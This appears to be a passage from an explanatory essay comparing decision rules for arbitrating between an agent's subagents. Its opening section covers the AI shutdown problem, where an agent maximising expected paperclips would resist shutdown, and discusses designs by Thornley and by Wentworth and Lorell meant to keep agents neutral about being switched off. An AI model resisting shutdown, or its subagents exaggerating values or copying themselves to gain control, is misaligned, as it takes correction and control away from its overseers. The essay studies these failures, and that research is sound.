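An agent that maximised its average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately for each length of run and ignores how likely each length is. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at each length, so it allows shutdown. Thornley proves that agents will behave this way if they also refuse to give anything up to shift the odds between outcomes they have no preference between. Similarly, someone who likes all ice-cream flavours equally wouldn't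 bribe the seller to rig a prize wheel. The protection depends on the agent losing something by resisting, which in this example is one paperclip.

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their pizza argument partly in response to this proposal. One can represent Thornley's agent as a committee of two, each with a veto. One member prefers any short run to any long one, ranks the short runs by paperclips and is indifferent among the long ones. The other does the reverse, so one of them vetoes every change in the length of the run.

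Suppose the possible outcomes include a short run that produces one paperclip, a short run that produces two, and a long run. A contract would let the agent sometimes swap the one-paperclip run for the long run, and sometimes swap the long run for the two-paperclip run. Long runs would be no more common than before in the situations the subagents had in mind. But the agent might now prefer the long run to the one-paperclip run, and in a new situation it might resist shutdown to get the long run.

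Thornley replies that an agent can avoid losses by making a plan and sticking to it, so it doesn't need to complete its preferences. Petersen's proofs support this. Thornley's agents also choose at random when they lack a preference, whereas the pizza committee keeps what it has. A trained network need not contain two subagents able to make a contract. Later training for better overall results seems more likely to complete the preferences without any negotiation, since Wentworth and Lorell's argument also works when a training process makes the change.

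Incomplete preferences have a drawback even if they last. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins while remaining neutral about how long each game lasted. The agents scored close to the maximum for both coin collection and neutrality. But the coin score compared each agent only with the best possible result for a game of the same length. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or 100 if it extends the game. A neutral agent would extend it half the time, average 50.5 coins, and still get full marks.

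Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather not have paid their taxes. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered a similar objection. The taxpayer prefers paying and staying free to keeping the money and going to jail, but the neutral agent has no such preference between runs of different lengths. That makes the agent consistent, though it still collects fewer coins. Thorstad doubts that this loss is worth accepting without better evidence that agents would resist a clear request to shut down when a catastrophe was at stake.

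*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead makes the value of shutting down depend on the instruction the agent has received, and ranks some considerations above others absolutely. No gain from the task could then outweigh disobeying, whereas in a weighted sum a large enough gain could outweigh even a very heavy penalty.

Wentworth and Lorell have also proposed their own design, in which two subagents can each veto anything the agent does. The working subagent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, whatever the agent does. The shutdown subagent plans as if somebody certainly will, so neither sees any point in trying to influence whether it is pressed. Each also thinks the case the other cares about will never happen, so they can easily agree that the working subagent will decide until somebody presses the button and the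 shutdown subagent will decide after that. Until then, the shutdown subagent vetoes anything that would make it harder to shut down later. This design depends on a contract between the subagents, whereas such a contract would weaken Thornley's design.

Wentworth and Lorell want the working subagent to have most of the bargaining power so that the agent is useful. But a subagent with a real veto can threaten to block every action until it gets an equal share. Making its vetoes fail one time in ten would weaken the threat a little, but it would also let one in ten attempts to disable the off switch succeed.

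## Which decision rules avoid which failures?

Decision rules other than vetoes also have drawbacks. Four problems are useful for comparing the rules: a majority may shut out a minority, the agent may deadlock, subagents may exaggerate, and a choice may matter far more to one subagent than to the rest.

Pairwise majority voting picks the short session, but it doesn't account for unequal stakes. If the essay is due tomorrow, writing now might be worth 100 to Work instead of 10. No subagent's ranking changes, so the short session still wins. The weighted sum switches to writing now, with 4 × 100 + 2 × 3 = 406 points, but it would also switch if Work falsely claimed that writing now was worth 100.

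A weighted sum can also give too much influence to an unlikely view with very high stakes, a problem that Newberry and Ord call fanaticism. They imagine a moral theory on which killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. If someone thinks this theory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, a weighted sum would make a car trip that kills 10,000 insects as bad as ten human deaths.

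### Drawing lots

An agent can protect minority subagents by picking one subagent at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and taking that subagent's favourite action. The person with the essay then writes now with probability 4/9, rests with probability 3/9 and does nothing with probability 2/9. The draw always produces a decision, and no subagent gains by misreporting its favourite.

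Some decision rules use only the subagents' rankings of three or more options. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that if no subagent can gain by lying under such a rule, and the rule never picks an option when every subagent prefers the same alternative, then it must be a random draw of this kind.

The draw gives Work 4.4 points on average, Rest 3.8 and Caution 4.0. The short session would give them 6, 6 and 5, but the draw can never choose it because none of them ranks it first. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* has a starker example, in which two theories each assign a compromise a value of 99. The draw can never choose the compromise, because each theory assigns 100 to an option that the other assigns 0.

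The same paper describes a theory that has 0.1 per cent of the weight and under which the agent should shut down the internet forever. If the agent draws a theory at random by weight at every step, the chance that it has drawn this one at least once reaches 63 per cent after 1,000 steps. Drawing only once, before the agent starts work, would reduce the risk. But different teams might each make a draw for their own agents, and every later change to the weights would require another draw.

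### The moral parliament

In Newberry and Ord's version of the moral parliament, delegates may trade votes, propose new options and make deals before each votes for one option. The vote uses the pretended lottery described earlier, in which the option with the most votes actually wins.

Suppose Work, Rest and Caution have 4, 3 and 2 delegates. Without a deal, they expect the same averages as in the random draw, so all three gain by agreeing to vote for the short session. But each can gain even more by breaking the agreement and voting for its favourite while the other two still vote for the short session.

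| | Expected value if it keeps the deal | Expected value if it alone breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 6 | 7.8 |
| Rest | 6 | 7.3 |
| Caution | 5 | 5.2 |

If all three break the agreement, "write now" gets the most votes and the person writes all evening. The lottery gives the delegates a reason to compromise, but they still need a binding contract to enforce the compromise.

Newberry and Ord apply their procedure to Kira, the diner with four views about eating animals. She can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. If she followed the view she finds most likely, which counts only human welfare, she would order the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because no delegates strongly object to it. The example doesn't say how much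 each group cares, so this is a judgement about how the negotiations would go.

They also argue that some versions of the parliament would accept compromises that no weighted sum would choose. Proportional chances voting may not be one of those versions. Suppose there are two equal groups of delegates, and each values its own preferred option at 10 and the other group's at 1. The vote would give each option an even chance, which is worth 5.5 to each group, so both would reject a compromise worth 5 to each unless they dislike risk. They would accept a compromise worth 6, but a weighted sum with equal weights would choose it too. The parliament's clearer advantage is that it doesn't need a common scale for the two groups' values.

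The parliament also has to decide how much to settle at once. If it makes decisions one at a time, it may end up with a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than some other series. A single decision covering the person's whole life would avoid this, but nobody could work it out. Newberry and Ord suggest convening the parliament when the moral stakes are substantial and the options are fairly clear.

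### Nash bargaining and its fallback

The mathematician John Nash proposed a different way to find a compromise in 1950. Each subagent compares an outcome with its *fallback*, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. The weighted version of Nash's rule chooses the outcome x that maximises

(u₁(x) − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^w₂ × …

where u is a subagent's value for the outcome, d is its value for the fallback and w is its weight. The rule considers lotteries as well as certain outcomes, but only those that leave no subagent below its fallback.

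In the essay example, the choice of fallback decides the result.

| What happens without agreement | Work, Rest and Caution get | Nash bargaining chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | 0, 2, 6 | Do nothing |
| The agent rests | 0, 10, 4 | Rest |
| The agent writes now | 10, 0, 3 | Write now |
| The agent draws lots by weight | 4.4, 3.8, 4.0 | Short session |
| Each subagent gets its worst outcome | 0, 0, 3 | Short session |

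If the fallback is doing nothing, no agreement is possible, because Caution prefers doing nothing to every other option. The rule protects Caution from a loss but deadlocks the agent, as the vetoes did. If doing nothing were worth only 4.5 to Caution, the rule would select the short session.

Subagents therefore have a reason to fight over the fallback before they bargain. If failing to agree means staying put, the subagent that wants rest could get its way by having the person on the sofa when bargaining begins.

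Unlike simple multiplication, Nash's rule doesn't depend on where each subagent's scale starts. Adding 20 to all of Work's values also adds 20 to its fallback, so the difference between each value and the fallback stays the same. Tripling all of Rest's values multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. The rule escapes the impossibility result for arbiters because the comparison between any two actions can depend on a third, the fallback.

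For the same reason, the rule's result doesn't change when a single decision matters ten times as much to Work as usual. The rule can respond to unequal stakes if the subagents bargain over several decisions together, because Work can then give way on unimportant evenings in return for getting its way before a deadline.

A subagent can still gain by exaggerating. Suppose Work and Rest have equal weights and ten hours to divide, and neither gets anything without an agreement. Every hour is worth the same to Rest, but Work values its hours at the square root of their number. If both are honest, Work gets 3 hours and 20 minutes. If Work claims to value every hour equally too, it gets 5 hours.

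### Geometric rationality

*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) describes Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, a rule for deciding how much of one's money to bet, as among the methods that tend to maximise a geometric average. A geometric average multiplies numbers and takes a root, whereas an ordinary average adds them and divides.

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that simply multiplying utilities assumes that the fallbacks are zero. With that assumption, the short session wins, as it did when the arbiter multiplied the values.

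A geometric average can also favour a lottery over any certain outcome. Suppose the only subagents are Work and Rest, with weights of 4 and 3, and the only options are writing now and resting. The weighted sum always picks writing now. The geometric average is highest if the agent writes with probability 4/7 and rests with probability 3/7, so the probability of each subagent's preferred option is proportional to that subagent's weight. An agent that maximises expected utility can be indifferent between the two options and the lottery, but it can never strictly prefer the lottery to both.

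This form of fairness can make a plan depend on events that never happen. Suppose Work and Rest have equal weights and value three ways to spend a weekend as follows.

| | Work | Rest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Film | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Trip with a friend | 3 | 12 | 36 |

If the friend is certain to be busy, the agent chooses the film. Now suppose the trip has an 80 per cent chance of going ahead, and the agent must plan what to do if it doesn't. Planning to write the essay gives Work an average of 3.2 and Rest 10.2, a product of 32.64. Planning to watch the film gives them 3 and 10.8, a product of 32.40. The agent plans to write, because the likely trip already favours Rest.

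If the friend cancels, an agent that recalculates will abandon its plan and watch the film. Garrabrant accepts that an agent should keep such plans, and so gives up the Independence axiom described earlier. Rest would then have to keep a bargain that turned out to give it nothing.

### Auctions

An auction can discourage exaggeration. In a *Vickrey auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so a bidder does best to bid exactly what winning is worth to it. Bidding more would change the outcome only by making it win at a price above that value.

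Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, used these auctions to run an agent. Each subagent can carry out one action, and at every step they bid for the right to act. The winner's profit is

reward + γ × highest bid at the next step − second-highest bid at this step

The winner in effect buys the current situation, changes it and sells the result to the next winner. Suppose one subagent can outline an essay, another can turn an outline into a finished essay worth 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The writer will bid 10 once an outline exists, which makes producing the outline worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the subagent that did the early work gets credit for the essay.

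The formula lets a buyer inflate a seller's apparent value, because the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest. A writer without close rivals could bid 50, pay very little and make the outline look worth 45. Overbidding can also keep a better subagent from winning. If winning is worth 1 to one subagent and 2 to another, they could settle on bids of 100 and 0. The first would win and pay nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 if it outbid the first.

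Chang and colleagues' remedy is to give every subagent a duplicate. Two equally capable writers should both bid 10, so the winner pays what it bid. They prove that if each subagent bids the true long-term value of its action, none can gain by changing its bid alone, and the agent as a whole acts optimally. The proof doesn't guarantee that the subagents will learn to make those bids.

In the simplest test, four actions earned rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Subagents with duplicates learned bids closest to these values. In another test, the agent had to move along a chain of states to reach a reward of 0.8, and the versions without duplicates didn't learn the best route. In a third, an agent without duplicates could get stuck in one state, although moving back and forth between two states would have earned more and more reward. Getting stuck this way resembles an attractor, but the bidding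 caused it.

Separate bidders may also adapt more easily. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learned a sequence of three actions and then had to change only the last. The auction agent adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as one that used PPO, a common learning method. This was a minimal example, chosen to suit a design in which one part can change without disturbing the others.

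All the bidders in these experiments ultimately earned their income from one reward, so unlike Work, Rest and Caution, they didn't disagree about what the agent should achieve. A simple auction also suits those three badly because a loser cares who wins. Caution, for example, would rather lose to Rest than to Work.

Economists have a more general method, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. The arbiter adds up the reported values, picks the action with the highest total, and charges each subagent for the loss it causes the others. With equal weights, the short session wins with 17 points. Without Rest, the arbiter would have picked writing now, which is worth 13 points to Work and Caution together. The short session is worth only 11 to them, so Rest pays the difference of 2. By the same calculation, Work pays 3 and Caution pays nothing.

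If Rest triples its reported values, resting wins with 34 points. But resting is worth only 4 to the other two, so Rest now pays 9. It gets 10 − 9 = 1 point, compared with 6 − 2 = 4 if it had reported honestly.

The charges have to matter to the subagents. An engineer could subtract them from the subagents' training rewards, but one point must then be worth the same to Rest as to Work. The mechanism discourages subagents from lying about their values on a common scale, but it doesn't provide that scale.

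### Taking turns

Scheduling, which Bhat and colleagues suggested as a model for arbitration, avoids the need for a common scale. An arbiter could share control between subagents much as an operating system shares a processor between programs, without comparing how much each turn is worth. In Bhat and colleagues' version, the designer states the trade-offs between the goals explicitly. Their programming language, A2BL, incorporates many of these ideas.

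One simple schedule would give Work four evenings out of every nine, Rest three and Caution two. Each subagent gets the same share on average as with the random draw, but without depending on luck. Under the draw, Caution has about a 10 per cent chance of getting no evenings out of nine.

Subagents gain nothing by exaggerating their values under a fixed schedule, because the schedule doesn't depend on what they report. But a fixed schedule doesn't adjust for deadlines, and it never produces the short session if each subagent takes its favourite action. The subagents could swap turns so that Work gets the evening before the essay is due, but only if Work can be trusted to give an evening back. A designer could instead add a rule that gives Work priority near deadlines.

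Subagents can divide some resources without taking turns. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations between charities in proportion to one's confidence in the moral theories that recommend them. Philanthropists distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. Work, Rest and Caution could likewise divide a three-hour evening into 80, 60 and 40 minutes, though they couldn't divide a yes-or-no decision such as whether to email the tutor.

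### Tests on trolley problems

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman tested two voting rules on agents that had to combine moral theories. The agents faced versions of the trolley problem on small grids. A runaway trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can divert it towards somebody else. The utilitarian theory counted everyone harmed, while the rule-based theory counted only harm that the agent caused. Each theory's weight was its *credence*, the degree of belief in it, which the designer set.

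Under *Nash voting*, each theory has the same budget for votes for or against actions. The arbiter multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total. The theories learn how to vote by competing against each other. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, and is different from Nash bargaining.

*Variance voting* doesn't let the theories choose their votes. It calculates them from each theory's values:

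score of an action = sum of credence × (Q − μ) / σ

Here Q is the theory's value for the action, μ is its average value for the available actions, and σ measures how widely its values typically vary across the decisions the agent faces. Dividing by σ prevents a theory from gaining influence by using larger numbers. If we apply the formula to this evening's choice alone, with the usual weights, the short session scores about 4 and every other action scores below zero.

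| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting the trolley harms one person and saves X | The theory with more credence won, whatever X was | A larger X made the agent more likely to divert the trolley |
| A third action offers a compromise | Almost never chose the compromise | Chose it when the credences were fairly close |
| An extra action would harm far more people | The extra action made no difference | The extra action often changed the choice, though the agent never took it |

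Nash voting ignored the stakes because a theory gains nothing by saving part of its budget when there is only one decision. When one budget had to cover two trolley problems in a row, and the number of people in the second wasn't known in advance, the theories sometimes saved votes for the second. Nash voting also produced some compromises when the theories trained without knowing which opponent they would face.

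The extra action affected variance voting because utilitarianism valued it at −300, which greatly increased that theory's σ and so weakened its votes on everything else. In a simplified version with one decision and X spread evenly between 1 and 10, utilitarianism needs about 37 per cent of the credence to make the agent divert the trolley when X is 10. Adding the extra action raises this to about 78 per cent.

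In a fourth test, the agent could save people by pushing a large man in front of the trolley, but first had to lie to his guard. When the theories used Q-learning, the agent often lied but then did not push the man, a bad outcome under both theories. The utilitarian subagent had voted for the lie because its forecast wrongly assumed that it would also control the next step. Variance voting with Sarsa largely avoided this, as did Nash voting. Changing the decision rule alone may therefore not prevent stalls caused by egocentric forecasts. The subagents also need something like empathic planning.

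These 2021 experiments used small networks and trained each version only once. Nash voting was often unstable, and where the results kept changing, Ecoffet and Lehman chose the plot that seemed most representative. The tests show that these failures can occur, but not how common they would be in larger systems.

### Voting or consensus among language models

Engineers now use similar rules to combine language models. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 designs, including voting, assigned roles and debate until the models agree. It describes the benefits and drawbacks of each design but does not test them against one another.

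In 2025, Lars Benedikt Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven procedures for reaching a group's final answer while keeping the discussion between models the same. Voting improved performance by 13.2 per cent on reasoning tasks, while procedures that required consensus improved it by 2.8 per cent on knowledge tasks. More rounds of discussion before a vote made the results worse.

One possible explanation is that voting preserves correct reasoning that a model might abandon during discussion, while consensus lets models correct one another's factual errors. As with the medical specialists, though, all the models shared the goal of answering correctly, so the results provide little evidence about which rule would suit subagents with conflicting goals.

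### Copies and weights

Duplicating subagents improved Chang and colleagues' auctions, but in other systems a subagent could gain power by copying itself. For example, if every copy of Caution gets its own 2 votes, three copies have 6, and "do nothing" beats "write now" when each subagent votes for its favourite.

Under some rules, a theory can gain by splitting into several versions even if the total number of votes is fixed. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a rule under which the strength of a theory's vote is the square root of its budget. A theory with 60 per cent of the budget has a strength of 0.77 and beats a theory with 40 per cent, which has a strength of 0.63. If the smaller theory splits into two versions with 20 per cent each, their combined strength is 0.89 and they win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence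 afterwards.

Copies can also avoid the charges in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Suppose two copies of Rest each claim that resting is worth 15 and otherwise report honestly. Resting then wins with 34 points. If the arbiter removes either copy to calculate its charge, resting still wins, by 19 to 17. Neither copy alone changes the outcome, so the arbiter charges neither.

The remedy is to keep each goal's total weight the same, however many subagents pursue it. In Nash bargaining, for instance, two copies of Rest, each with half its weight, have the same effect as one Rest. But the designer has to recognise the copies. This is difficult in a trained network, where two subagents might have different histories and still want almost the same things.

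Somebody also has to decide how much weight, or credence, each goal deserves. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that designers could use their own beliefs or survey the people affected. They also trained their agents on many credences, so that a designer could change them later without retraining. They leave open how an agent might revise its own credences. An agent that could do so would need protection against a subagent using a temporary majority to increase its own weight.

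Weights could also change by a fixed rule, as when the arbiter carries them forward to keep a plan consistent, but a designer must still choose the starting weights. The designer must also choose a fallback for Nash bargaining, a currency for auctions, and a division of time for scheduling. Each of these choices can favour one subagent as effectively as giving it extra votes.

### The rules compared

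In this table, "proved" includes failures that a worked example is enough to establish. "Tested" means researchers observed the result in learning agents, and "argued" means the claim has been neither proved nor tested.

| Rule | Excluded minorities | Deadlock | Exaggeration | Unequal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | A stable majority can always win (proved) | Cycles can leave no winner (proved) | Can pay (proved) | Ignored (proved) |
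| Weighted sum | A subagent can lose every time (proved) | Egocentric forecasts can stall it (proved, tested) | Can pay (proved) | Counted, given a common scale (proved) |
| Random draw by weight | Each has a chance every time (proved) | Always selects an action (proved) | Never pays (proved) | Ignored (proved) |
| Moral parliament with proportional chances | Delegates have a reason to include them (argued) | Always selects an action, if ties are broken (proved) | Newberry and Ord assume honesty (argued) | Counted through vote trading (argued) |
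| Nash bargaining | Nobody falls below the fallback (proved) | Can stay at the fallback (proved) | Can pay (proved) | Counted only across several decisions (proved) |
| Nash voting | The theory with less credence lost single decisions (tested) | Training was often unstable (tested) | Theories voted tactically (tested) | Ignored in one decision, partly counted over two (tested) |
| Variance voting | Found compromises (tested) | Selects the highest score, but forecasts still matter (proved) | Needs access to true values (argued) | Counted, but an unused option can distort them (tested) |
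| Auctions with duplicates | The highest bidder takes control (proved) | Duplicates prevented a stall (tested) | Truthful bids are an equilibrium (proved) | Counted, given a common currency (argued) |
| Fixed schedule | Each gets its turns (proved) | Somebody is always in control (proved) | Never pays (proved) | Ignored unless subagents swap turns (argued) |
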